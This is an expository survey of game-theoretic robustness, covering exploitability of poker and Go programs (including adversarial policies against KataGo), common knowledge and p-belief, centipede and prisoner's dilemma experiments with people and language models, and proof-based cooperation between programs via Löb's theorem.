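(d+1)k/√T + (2d+1)jε,

where T is the number of rounds of CFR in each computation, ε is the error in the estimates, and k and j are constants that depend on the game. Quadrupling T halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged, and both grow in proportion to d. The formula gives a rate, but it can't give an actual limit on losses without values for k and j.

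Testers can instead look for an opponent that beats the program. The best opponent wins at least as much as any other, so an attacker's average winnings above the value of the game are a lower bound on exploitability. A failed attack doesn't establish an upper bound, because a better attacker may exist.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simple attacker of this kind. It works out how likely the program is to hold each pair of cards, then picks the action that would be best if nobody bet again. The top three programs in that year's competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. Lisý and Bowling tested two of them and two older programs, and the attacker won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from each, over four times what a player would lose by folding every hand (0.75).

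The same method gave a useless result for another program, which took full account of the cards but considered only a few bet sizes. The attacker lost 536 thousandths per hand when it was restricted to those bet sizes, although the best opponent with the same choices would have won 90. It won 2,403 when it could use 56 bet sizes.

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker rules with a trained attacker. Beating a program that doesn't change is an ordinary learning problem for a single agent. In Leduc poker, a game small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, their attackers found between 86% and nearly 100% of the exploitability of the tested strategies. In chess, their attacker couldn't exploit a program they had trained for at least 100,000 steps. But that program was too weak to beat the standard chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so the attacker's failure was no evidence that the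 program was hard to beat.

### Weak players that beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, so nobody can calculate a strong program's exploitability exactly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play. Each attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used that program's network to predict KataGo's replies.

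Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. They blocked this strategy and trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

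KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where it is much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. It lost 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, a setting that can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits, and its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

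A perfect player who took each colour equally often would win at least half of its games. KataGo's 97.3% loss rate against the attacker therefore means its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, so, like the opponent who always plays paper, it is a bad player in general that happens to beat KataGo.

A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

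These figures may make KataGo look worse than it is. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one hidden losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. How hard a weakness is to find therefore matters as well as its size, and a good defence might make attacks impractical even if it can't rule them out.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

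Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). First, they attacked newer KataGo networks that had trained on many more ring positions. Second, they trained another copy of KataGo over nine rounds, in which it learned to beat an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat it again. Third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, adds a result for the December 2023 network at high search.

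| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Training on attacks did help, particularly when the program searched deeply. With less than 5% as much training, a new attacker that wasn't used in the nine rounds beat the final program in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096 visits.

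Nearly all the successful attacks were variants of the ring trick, and people find these variants about equally easy to stop. The defended programs learned to stop the versions they had seen without learning the general idea. One new kind of attack got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and they think that training on enough different attacks might make a Go program fully secure. The obstacle is finding those attacks, since training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender over the nine rounds.

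### The position in late 2026

Against ordinary good play, KataGo is still stronger than any human. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it in July 2026, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls a first. But according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Even with these advantages, Shin lost the first game.

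A month later the former world champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing "dumb", messy moves, even after giving the program nine stones. The best player in the world needs a two-stone start to win by playing well. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Ke as saying that the messy moves exploit a bug and that beating the program this way isn't a win on strength. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured win rate, but it agrees with what Wang and colleagues' expert had done.

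Researchers can now measure exploitability exactly in larger games than before. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) did so for five games with hidden information, over more than 7,000 training runs. Methods designed to approach equilibrium, including some based on CFR, did no better at limiting worst-case losses than general-purpose learning methods trained by self-play, at least in games of this size.

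*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with other methods in games over 10,000 times larger than Leduc poker, but had to rely on matches between programs for its largest games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also calculates exact best replies, because a program can do well in tests against fixed opponents and yet be easy to exploit.

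## Games in which payoffs or rationality are almost common knowledge

Anyone who works out an equilibrium strategy for poker assumes that the opponent knows the rules and the stakes. Getting this assumption slightly wrong does little harm in a zero-sum game, but when players need to coordinate, even a one-in-a-million doubt about it can change what both of them do.

Theorems about games usually assume that the payoffs are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, defines common knowledge using a list of possible states. Each player's information divides the states into groups, and the player can't tell apart the states within a group. A player knows a fact if it is true in every state of the group that contains the actual state.

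Suppose someone rolls a die in secret, then tells Ann only whether the result is 1–3, 4–5 or 6, and Ben only whether it is 1–2, 3–4, 5 or 6. If the die shows 4, Ann and Ben both know that the result is at least 3. But Ben thinks it could be a 3, in which case Ann would think it could be a 1, so Ben doesn't know that Ann knows. A fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every state that can be reached from the actual one by a chain of steps, each between two states that Ann or Ben can't tell apart. Here a chain connects all the results from 1 to 5, so "at least 3" is common knowledge only when the die shows 6.

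### The email game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that players can be very close to common knowledge and still behave quite differently from players who have it. In this version of the game, Ann and Ben want to meet at a café if it rains and at the beach if it is dry. Going to the beach alone costs $2.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the café | $1 each | $0 each |
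| Both at the beach | $0 each | $1 each |
| One at each place | café $0, beach −$2 | café $0, beach −$2 |

The chance of rain is 51%, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein’s Proof*. Only Ann can see the weather. If it is dry, her computer automatically emails Ben's. Ben's computer confirms the message, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a probability ε, here one in a million, of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Before deciding where to go, Ann and Ben each see how many messages their own computer has sent.

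1. *It rains, so Ann's computer sends nothing.* The café is at least as good for Ann as the beach whatever Ben does, so suppose she goes there.
2. *Ben's computer has sent nothing.* Either it is raining, or it is dry and Ann's message went missing. The chance that it is dry is only about one in a million. Going to the beach would almost certainly cost Ben $2, so he goes to the café.
3. *Ann's computer has sent one message.* Either her message went missing or Ben's reply did. The loss of her message is slightly more likely, because Ben's computer replies only if her message arrives. So the chance that Ben has sent nothing and is at the café is more than one half. The beach is therefore worth less than ½ × (−$2) + ½ × $1 = −$0.50 to Ann, and the café is worth at least $0.
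4. *Ben's computer has sent one message.* Either his reply went missing, in which case Ann has sent one message and is at the café, or her second message did. The odds are the same as in step 3, so Ben goes to the café.

The same argument applies to every later message, so both go to the café no matter how many messages arrive. On a dry day the computers send a million messages on average before one is lost.

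The failure is abrupt. If messages never went missing, dry weather would be common knowledge, and Ann and Ben could earn $1 each by meeting at the beach, but for any ε above zero, they earn nothing on dry days. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the game, reaches the same conclusion with more realistic message timing and larger groups of players.

A million confirmations create a very long chain of "Ann knows that Ben knows that Ann knows", but they are not nearly as good as common knowledge. Whoever sent the last message received no reply, and so thinks it slightly more likely than not that the message was lost. Reducing ε, the chance that any given message is lost, lengthens the exchange but keeps that probability above one half.

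Ann and Ben would do better with a simpler system. Suppose Ann's computer sends one message on dry days and Ben's never replies. Ann is 99.9999% sure that Ben has received the message, so if he goes to the beach whenever he receives it, going there is worth $0.999997 to her on average. Meeting at the beach on dry days is now an equilibrium, and they fail to meet there on a dry day only when the message is lost.

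### Common p-belief

In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a measure that distinguishes these two systems. A player p-believes a fact if they give it a probability of at least p. The fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. Like common knowledge, this requires infinitely many levels of belief, but each level needs only a high probability.

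With a single message and no replies, dry weather is common 0.999999-belief whenever the message arrives. With endless confirmations, it is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, because whoever sent the last message doubts whether it arrived. Going to the beach is worthwhile only if you are at least two thirds sure that the other person will be there. As soon as ε rises above zero, the highest p for which dry weather can be common p-belief falls from 1 to just under one half, which is below two thirds, so the prediction jumps.

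Monderer and Samet proved that if p is close to 1 and the payoffs of a game are very probably common p-belief, then every equilibrium of the exact game has a counterpart in which the players almost always make the same choices. This counterpart is an ε-equilibrium. A player who is at least 99% sure of both the payoffs and the others' choices can gain at most 1% of the range of payoffs by doing something else. In Ann and Ben's game the range is $3, so either could gain at most three cents.

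Common p-belief also gives an approximate version of a theorem about disagreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities and then receive different information, they can't end up with different probabilities for an event when those probabilities are common knowledge. They can still differ if each only knows the other's probability. In one of Liang's examples, one person gives an event probability 1/2 and the other 1/3, and each knows the other's figure, but one of them doesn't know that the other knows.

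Monderer and Samet showed that if two people's probabilities for an event are common p-belief, the probabilities differ by at most 2(1−p). Zvika Neeman later halved this bound to 1−p. The tighter bound holds because each person's probability is a weighted average of a shared number, which has weight at least p, and some other number between 0 and 1. For example, two people whose probabilities are common 0.99-belief can disagree by at most one percentage point.

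### How doubt spreads

An outsider can rarely check what players believe about each other's beliefs. In 1997 Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris asked what follows if we know only that the payoffs are very probably those of the exact game. They called an equilibrium robust if every game that meets this condition has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour.

Suppose everyone knows that it is dry, but there is a 1% chance that Ann is sunburnt and will go to the café whatever happens. Ben may receive a hint about this, Ann may receive a hint about Ben's hint, and so on. If going to the beach alone costs $2, a player avoids the beach if they think there is more than a one-third chance that the other is at the café. So if one player avoids the beach in one situation, the other may avoid it in a further situation that is up to twice as probable. This can repeat until nobody ever goes to the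 beach.

If going alone costs only $0.50, a player avoids the beach only when the chance that the other is at the café exceeds two thirds. Each further situation in which a player avoids the beach must then be less than half as probable as the one that caused it. The chance that anyone avoids the beach is therefore at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%, whatever hints the players receive.

Kajii and Morris proved a general version of this. With two players, an equilibrium is robust if, for some probability p below one half, each player does best to play their part whenever they are at least p sure that the other will play theirs. Meeting at the beach meets this condition when going there alone costs $0.50, because p is then one third. When going alone costs $2, p for the beach rises to two thirds, and meeting at the café meets the condition instead. With more players, the required probabilities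 must add up to less than 1, which is harder to satisfy in a large group. Many games have no robust equilibrium.

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved a more pessimistic result in 2007 about rationalisable actions. An action is rationalisable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other players in which they too choose rationalisable actions. On a dry day, the café and the beach are both rationalisable. Weinstein and Yildiz showed that we can make any rationalisable action the only rationalisable one by changing the players' beliefs as little as we like. Their proof assumes that for every action, some conceivable payoffs would make it the best choice whatever the others did.

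Tiny changes in belief can therefore make players choose the beach even when going alone costs $2. Suppose there is a small chance that Ben works at the beach and will be there whatever the others do. A player who is more than two thirds sure that Ben will be there will go too, as will a player who is more than two thirds sure that the first player will go, and so on. After twenty such steps, a player's beliefs may match common knowledge for about twenty levels, but the beach is still their only rationalisable choice.

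This is consistent with Kajii and Morris, who limit how likely the unusual situations can be in advance. Each of the twenty steps leads to a situation less than half as probable as the last, so the final one is less than a millionth as probable as Ben's working at the beach. Weinstein and Yildiz's result matters to someone who knows the players' beliefs only up to some finite number of levels and has no idea how likely those beliefs were to arise.

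### Why zero-sum games are stable

These failures depend on the players' need to coordinate. Suppose Ann and Ben use the same email system but play a zero-sum game whose payoffs depend on the weather. Ann always sees the weather, so she can play the strategy that would be best if the weather were common knowledge. Ben learns nothing more about her choice from his message count than he would from the weather, so she wins at least as much on average as she would if the weather were common knowledge.

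Ben can assume that it is dry if a message arrives and raining if none does. He is wrong only when it is dry and the first message is lost, which has probability 0.49ε, and the mistake costs him at most $2. The value of the game therefore changes by at most 0.98ε dollars, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent when ε is one in a million.

In *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021) prove this kind of stability for all zero-sum games. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, switching from one system of information to another can't change the value of the game by more than the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two systems give to each combination of facts and signals. They also prove that information like that in the email game becomes equivalent to common knowledge as ε shrinks.

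Agreement on a fixed number of levels of belief, however large, does not guarantee a small error in every zero-sum game. This follows from an infinite sequence of systems that Gensbittel and colleagues construct, in which both players learn more and more. Systems far along the sequence agree on many levels of belief, but for any two systems in the sequence, some zero-sum game has values that differ by at least a fixed amount.

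### Common knowledge of rationality

Players can also doubt each other's rationality. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, call a player rational if their strategy is a best response given their beliefs. Common knowledge that all players are rational implies only that their strategies are rationalisable. Showing that the players are in equilibrium requires further assumptions, such as that they start from the same beliefs and treat each other's choices as independent.

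Aumann proved a stronger result in 1995 for games in which players take turns, see every move and never face a tie between outcomes. If the players' rationality is common knowledge, they play the moves found by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and reasoning back to the start.

The best-known example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with six turns. A pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. The player whose turn it is either passes or ends the game by taking 75% of the pot, leaving 25% for the other player. If the last player passes, both get nothing in one variant and split the pot equally in another.

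At the sixth turn, the second player gets 180 by taking, more than by passing. The first player expects this, so they would rather take 150 at the fifth turn than receive 60 at the sixth. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so the first player takes at once. The first player then gets 30 and the second gets 10, although they would have got 60 and 180 if both had passed until the sixth turn.

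Game theorists have long treated this as a paradox. If the first player passes, the second has just seen a move that common knowledge of rationality ruled out. Aumann's theorem requires that every player would choose rationally even at turns the game should never reach. After seeing the first player pass, the second might reasonably stop believing this.

A modest doubt that the second player will take is enough to change the first player's opening move. Suppose the first player plans to pass and then take at the third turn. They get 90 if the second player passes and 20 if the second player takes, compared with 30 for taking at once. Passing is therefore better if the second player is more than one-in-seven likely to pass.

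A level of confidence in the other player's rationality that justifies backward induction in a short game can be far too low in a long one. Suppose the second player either always passes or takes at the first opportunity. In the six-turn game, the first player does better to pass until the fifth turn if the chance that the second player always passes is above 7.7%. In a hundred-turn game with the same rule for the pot, a chance of 0.34% is enough to justify passing until turn 99.

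### Cooperation that is almost an equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they play T rounds and both know T, backward induction leads both to defect in every round, so each earns T points instead of the 3T they would earn by always cooperating.

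In an endless game, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after any defection, if both have a discount factor of at least one half. This threat fails in every game with a known last round, even one that lasts a million rounds.

Roy Radner used ε-equilibria in 1980 to remove this kind of gap between long games and endless ones. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. The best way to exploit this is to defect only in the last round, which gains 5 − 3 = 2 points. Defecting earlier gains the same 2 points but then loses 2 in every remaining round. Averaged over T rounds, the most a player can gain is therefore 2/T points per round. With 200 rounds this is 0.01, so full cooperation is a 0.01-equilibrium.

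One could object that the gain is small only because Radner averages it over the whole game. A player who cooperates in the last round gives up 2 points in that round. If every choice has to be within 0.01 points of the best, a player must defect in the last round, and backward induction again rules out cooperation in all the others. Whether long cooperation counts as nearly rational thus depends on whether ε limits the average loss over the game or the loss from each choice.

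Relaxing exact optimality can also create equilibria where there were none. When players can't choose at random, many games have no equilibrium. If payoffs are independent random numbers from a continuous range, the probability that a game has an equilibrium tends to about 63% as the number of players grows. Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, prove that the probability of an ε-equilibrium tends to 100% for every ε above zero, so the limit again jumps at zero.

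### A small chance of a cooperative opponent

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that even players who optimise exactly can cooperate if they aren't quite certain of each other's rationality. In their model, there is a small chance that one player always uses tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's previous move.

Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that your opponent plays tit-for-tat and a 99% chance that they always defect. You could cooperate until they defect and then defect yourself. Against a defector, you score 1 point less than if you always defected. Against tit-for-tat, you score 3T points over T rounds instead of T + 4, a gain of 2T − 4. On average, this strategy scores higher than always defecting if the game has at least 52 rounds.

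A rational opponent can take advantage of this by cooperating, which leaves you unsure whether they are playing tit-for-tat, so you go on cooperating. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper bound that depends on the payoffs and the chance of tit-for-tat, but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore average nearly 3 points per round. Exact common knowledge of rationality would give them only 1, so this prediction too changes abruptly in long games.

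Uncertainty about patience has similar effects. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, studies infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each player knows only their own discount factor, which measures patience. Maor proves that checking two conditions per player is enough, without checking infinitely many levels of belief, provided that only players above a minimum discount factor cooperate. A player who cooperates must be sufficiently confident that the other will too, and a player who doesn't must consider it sufficiently unlikely that the other will.

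For payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player with a discount factor of 0.5 needs to be at least 50% sure that the other will cooperate. With a discount factor of 0.9, about 6% is enough, because a patient player has much more to gain from future rounds. Maor also finds that an ε-equilibrium preserves nearly all the cooperation that complete information would allow under some definitions of almost complete information, but that there may be no such ε-equilibrium under others.

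### Experiments with people

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first centipede experiment in 1992. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) describes their results as grossly inconsistent with backward induction. The first player ended the game on the first move in only 37 of 662 games, and both players passed at every turn in 23.

People may pass because they can't do the reasoning, because they care about the other player's winnings, or because they expect the other player to pass. Experiments with chess players help separate these explanations. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that 69% of games between chess players ended at the first turn. Students stopped earlier when they knew they were playing against a chess player, which suggests that both a player's own ability and their beliefs about the opponent matter.

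Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found the opposite in 2011. Their chess players almost never ended the centipede game at the first turn, although many of them used backward induction correctly in a separate game that tested only that skill. Their performance in that game didn't predict how early they stopped in the centipede game. Passing is therefore poor evidence that a player can't reason backwards, and it may earn more than stopping when others pass too.

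### Experiments with language models

Saponara and colleagues gave both versions of the six-turn centipede game to eight language models, which had to answer without reasoning first. They measured the probability that each model would take at each turn and compared these probabilities with the choices of 326 people in an earlier experiment.

At most turns, GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B almost always took, as backward induction predicts. But GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B scored below 23% overall on a test of whether they understood the game, so they probably weren't using backward induction. In the version with an equal split at the end, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from the third turn on.

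On average, the models' probabilities of taking differed from people's by 0.32 in the version that ends with nothing and by 0.46 in the version that ends with an equal split. Telling the models to act on the social preferences measured in people reduced these gaps to 0.24 and 0.28. Even with this instruction, an agent that tossed a coin at every turn would have been closer to people than six of the eight models were in the version that ends with nothing.

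*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on games that included the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompts specified ten rounds. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
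| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's sudden change in the last round with the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, but there is a simpler explanation. Gemini 3 Pro and the other larger models played only against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat. The best reply to tit-for-tat over ten rounds is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32 points. A model can find this reply by noticing that its opponent reciprocates, without any theory of the opponent's rationality.

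Against tit-for-tat, cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30 points and always defecting earns 14. Compared with the best reply, a model that never defects loses 0.2 points per round, which is Radner's 2/T for a ten-round game, while a model that follows backward induction and always defects loses 1.8. GPT-5 Nano's play is the closest in the table to what common knowledge of rationality predicts, but it would do much worse against tit-for-tat than a model that always cooperates.

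These percentages are averages over ten kinds of game, and backward induction doesn't predict zero cooperation in all of them. In one, for example, players share a resource that collapses if they take too much. The larger models also played each game only once against each opponent. The difference between 57% and 0% is too large for these problems to explain, but smaller differences between models may not mean much.

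Backward induction also requires players to know when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through round 15 of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. The paper first treated this as a departure from backward induction. It was later corrected because nobody had told the models how many rounds there would be, and cooperation can be an equilibrium in that case.

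Success in the prisoner's dilemma may be weak evidence of success in games like Ann and Ben's. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play against each other, simple strategies and people. The models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, including the prisoner's dilemma, but played suboptimally when they had to coordinate.

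## Cooperation between programs that search for proofs of limited length

A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no later round in which to punish a defector, so each player does best to defect. That can change if the players submit computer programs to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code first. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both programs cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one program defects, its owner gets 4 points and the other player gets 0.

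A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by submitting a different one. In the oldest cooperative example, from the 1980s, both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each player gets 3, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. But an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect. Looser checks of the text can be exploited. In AXRP's *49* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk research, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

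*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. The paper's program FairBot looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

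### Löb's theorem

It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and both outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, seem to fit their code. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 settles the question. It applies to any proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic:

*If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P.*

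By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself, even though that statement only expresses trust in the system's own proofs. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

1. From the second program's code, if A has a proof, then B is true. From the first program's code, if B has a proof, then A is true.
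2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true. The system can prove this, because it follows from the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The programs don't need to have the same text to cooperate. Two FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do many pairs that use different axioms.

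Löb's theorem assumes that the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". The theorem's proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then P is true."

1. If S has a proof, the system can check that proof, and so it can also prove "S has a proof".
2. Combining S with "S has a proof" gives P. So if S has a proof, P has one too.
3. By the assumption about P, it follows that if S has a proof, then P is true.
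4. This is exactly what S asserts, so the system has just proved S.
5. The system can check this proof of S, and by step 3 it can then prove P.

### A limit on the length of proofs

No program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, so FairBot as defined above can't run. FairBot(k) is a version that can run, because it checks only proofs of up to k characters before giving up. One might expect two such programs to defect, because "I cooperate if you cooperate if I cooperate…" seems to need an endless proof.

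Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two such programs cooperate whenever k, the limit on proof length, is above some threshold. Their limits don't have to be equal, as long as both are high enough. His proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for a family of statements P(k), one for each k. Suppose the system can prove, for all large k, that if P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then P(k) is true. Then P(k) has such a proof for all large k, provided that checking a proof inside the system doesn't itself require too long a proof.

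Let E(ℓ) be the length the system needs to prove that a given proof of length ℓ exists. One general argument covers every k, and applying it to a particular k mostly requires writing k down, which takes about log k digits. In Löb's argument, the system then proves that its own proof exists, which takes up to E(c log k) characters for some constant c. The condition is that, for every c, k exceeds E(c log k) once k is large enough. This holds if E grows like any fixed power of ℓ. But if E(ℓ) were 2^ℓ, E(c log₂ k) would be k^c, which is larger than k whenever c is above 1, so the theorem would not apply.

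Below the threshold, both programs defect, and their owners get 1 point each instead of 3. For example, neither search can succeed if k is less than the length of the statement "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)", because a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves. Each program either finds a proof or doesn't, so increasing k doesn't gradually bring the result closer to the exact theorem's. But a low limit never makes FairBot(k) exploitable, because any proof it does find is still valid.

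Nobody has calculated the threshold. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved the bounded theorem for a specific proof system and checked it with the proof assistant Lean. They showed that the computation needed to check a proof grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This guarantees that a threshold exists, but the bound is too loose to be useful, because (log₂k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². The true threshold may be far lower. For instance, if the whole argument took 1,000 × log₂k characters, a limit of 14,000 would be enough.

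The search is impractical even with a low limit. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ texts of 100 characters. A program could sometimes find a proof quickly by trying Löb's argument first, but it would have to rule out all the other texts before defecting. Duclaux and colleagues therefore work out mathematically what the programs do, without running them.

### When more searching makes things worse

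A longer search doesn't always help. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect and, unlike FairBot, cooperates if it finds no proof. With a very low limit on proof length, two copies find no proofs and cooperate. With a high enough limit, Löb's theorem applies to "both defect" as it did to "both cooperate", so both copies find a proof and defect.

Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and leaves the length of every proof unchanged, so the two programs must make opposite choices. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot must defect and the other program must cooperate.

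Other results of the exact theory may fail when proof length is limited. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 4 points instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. With no limit on proof length, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

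PrudentBot's second proof is harder than its first. FairBot defects against a constant defector only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. Proving that this search fails requires assuming that the axioms are consistent, since inconsistent axioms prove everything. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot use consistency as an extra axiom in its second search. Without that axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself.

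If both of PrudentBot's searches are limited to proofs of k characters, it has to prove within about k characters that the axioms yield no contradiction within about k characters. A system can prove this for any given k by checking every possible proof up to that length, but nobody knows whether there is a proof of only about k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show that if there isn't, two PrudentBots both defect, as do PrudentBot and FairBot. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to hold for limited searches "with the right parameters". That may still be true if PrudentBot's second search has a much higher limit than its first.

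### From proof to high probability

Few real agents could prove anything about each other. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld for AXRP, sees the proofs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs. Oesterheld also sees the proofs this way, but neither claims to know whether such a theorem holds.

Löb's theorem doesn't carry over directly to probabilities. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they are at least 99% sure that both will cooperate. If each gives this a probability of 1%, both defect, and their low estimates were justified. Each also knows that it isn't 99% sure, so the statement "if I were 99% sure that we'd both cooperate, we would" is true because its first half is false. The condition of Löb's theorem therefore holds, but the probability each program gives to mutual cooperation is 98 percentage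 points below what the conclusion requires. As Abram Demski puts it in *Comparing Payor and Loeb*, an agent can think that its belief about a claim is very probably accurate without giving the claim a high probability. A proof system can't get into this position, because it can't prove that a statement has no proof without proving its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system can't do that.

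Löb's argument also fails at step 2 of its proof, which combines two statements to derive a third. An agent that is 99% sure of each of the two may be only 98% sure of the third, which is below the 99% standard.

A related result, Payor's lemma, avoids this step. It suggests a different rule for programs that share the same beliefs. Each program cooperates if it is at least 99% sure of T, the statement that being 99% sure of mutual cooperation would bring it about.

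1. If both programs cooperate, T is true, whatever they believe.
2. T is therefore at least as probable as mutual cooperation, so programs that are 99% sure of mutual cooperation are also 99% sure of T.
3. Under the rule, programs that are 99% sure of T cooperate. So being 99% sure of mutual cooperation does bring it about, which is what T asserts.
4. The programs can follow this proof of T, so they are sure of T and cooperate.

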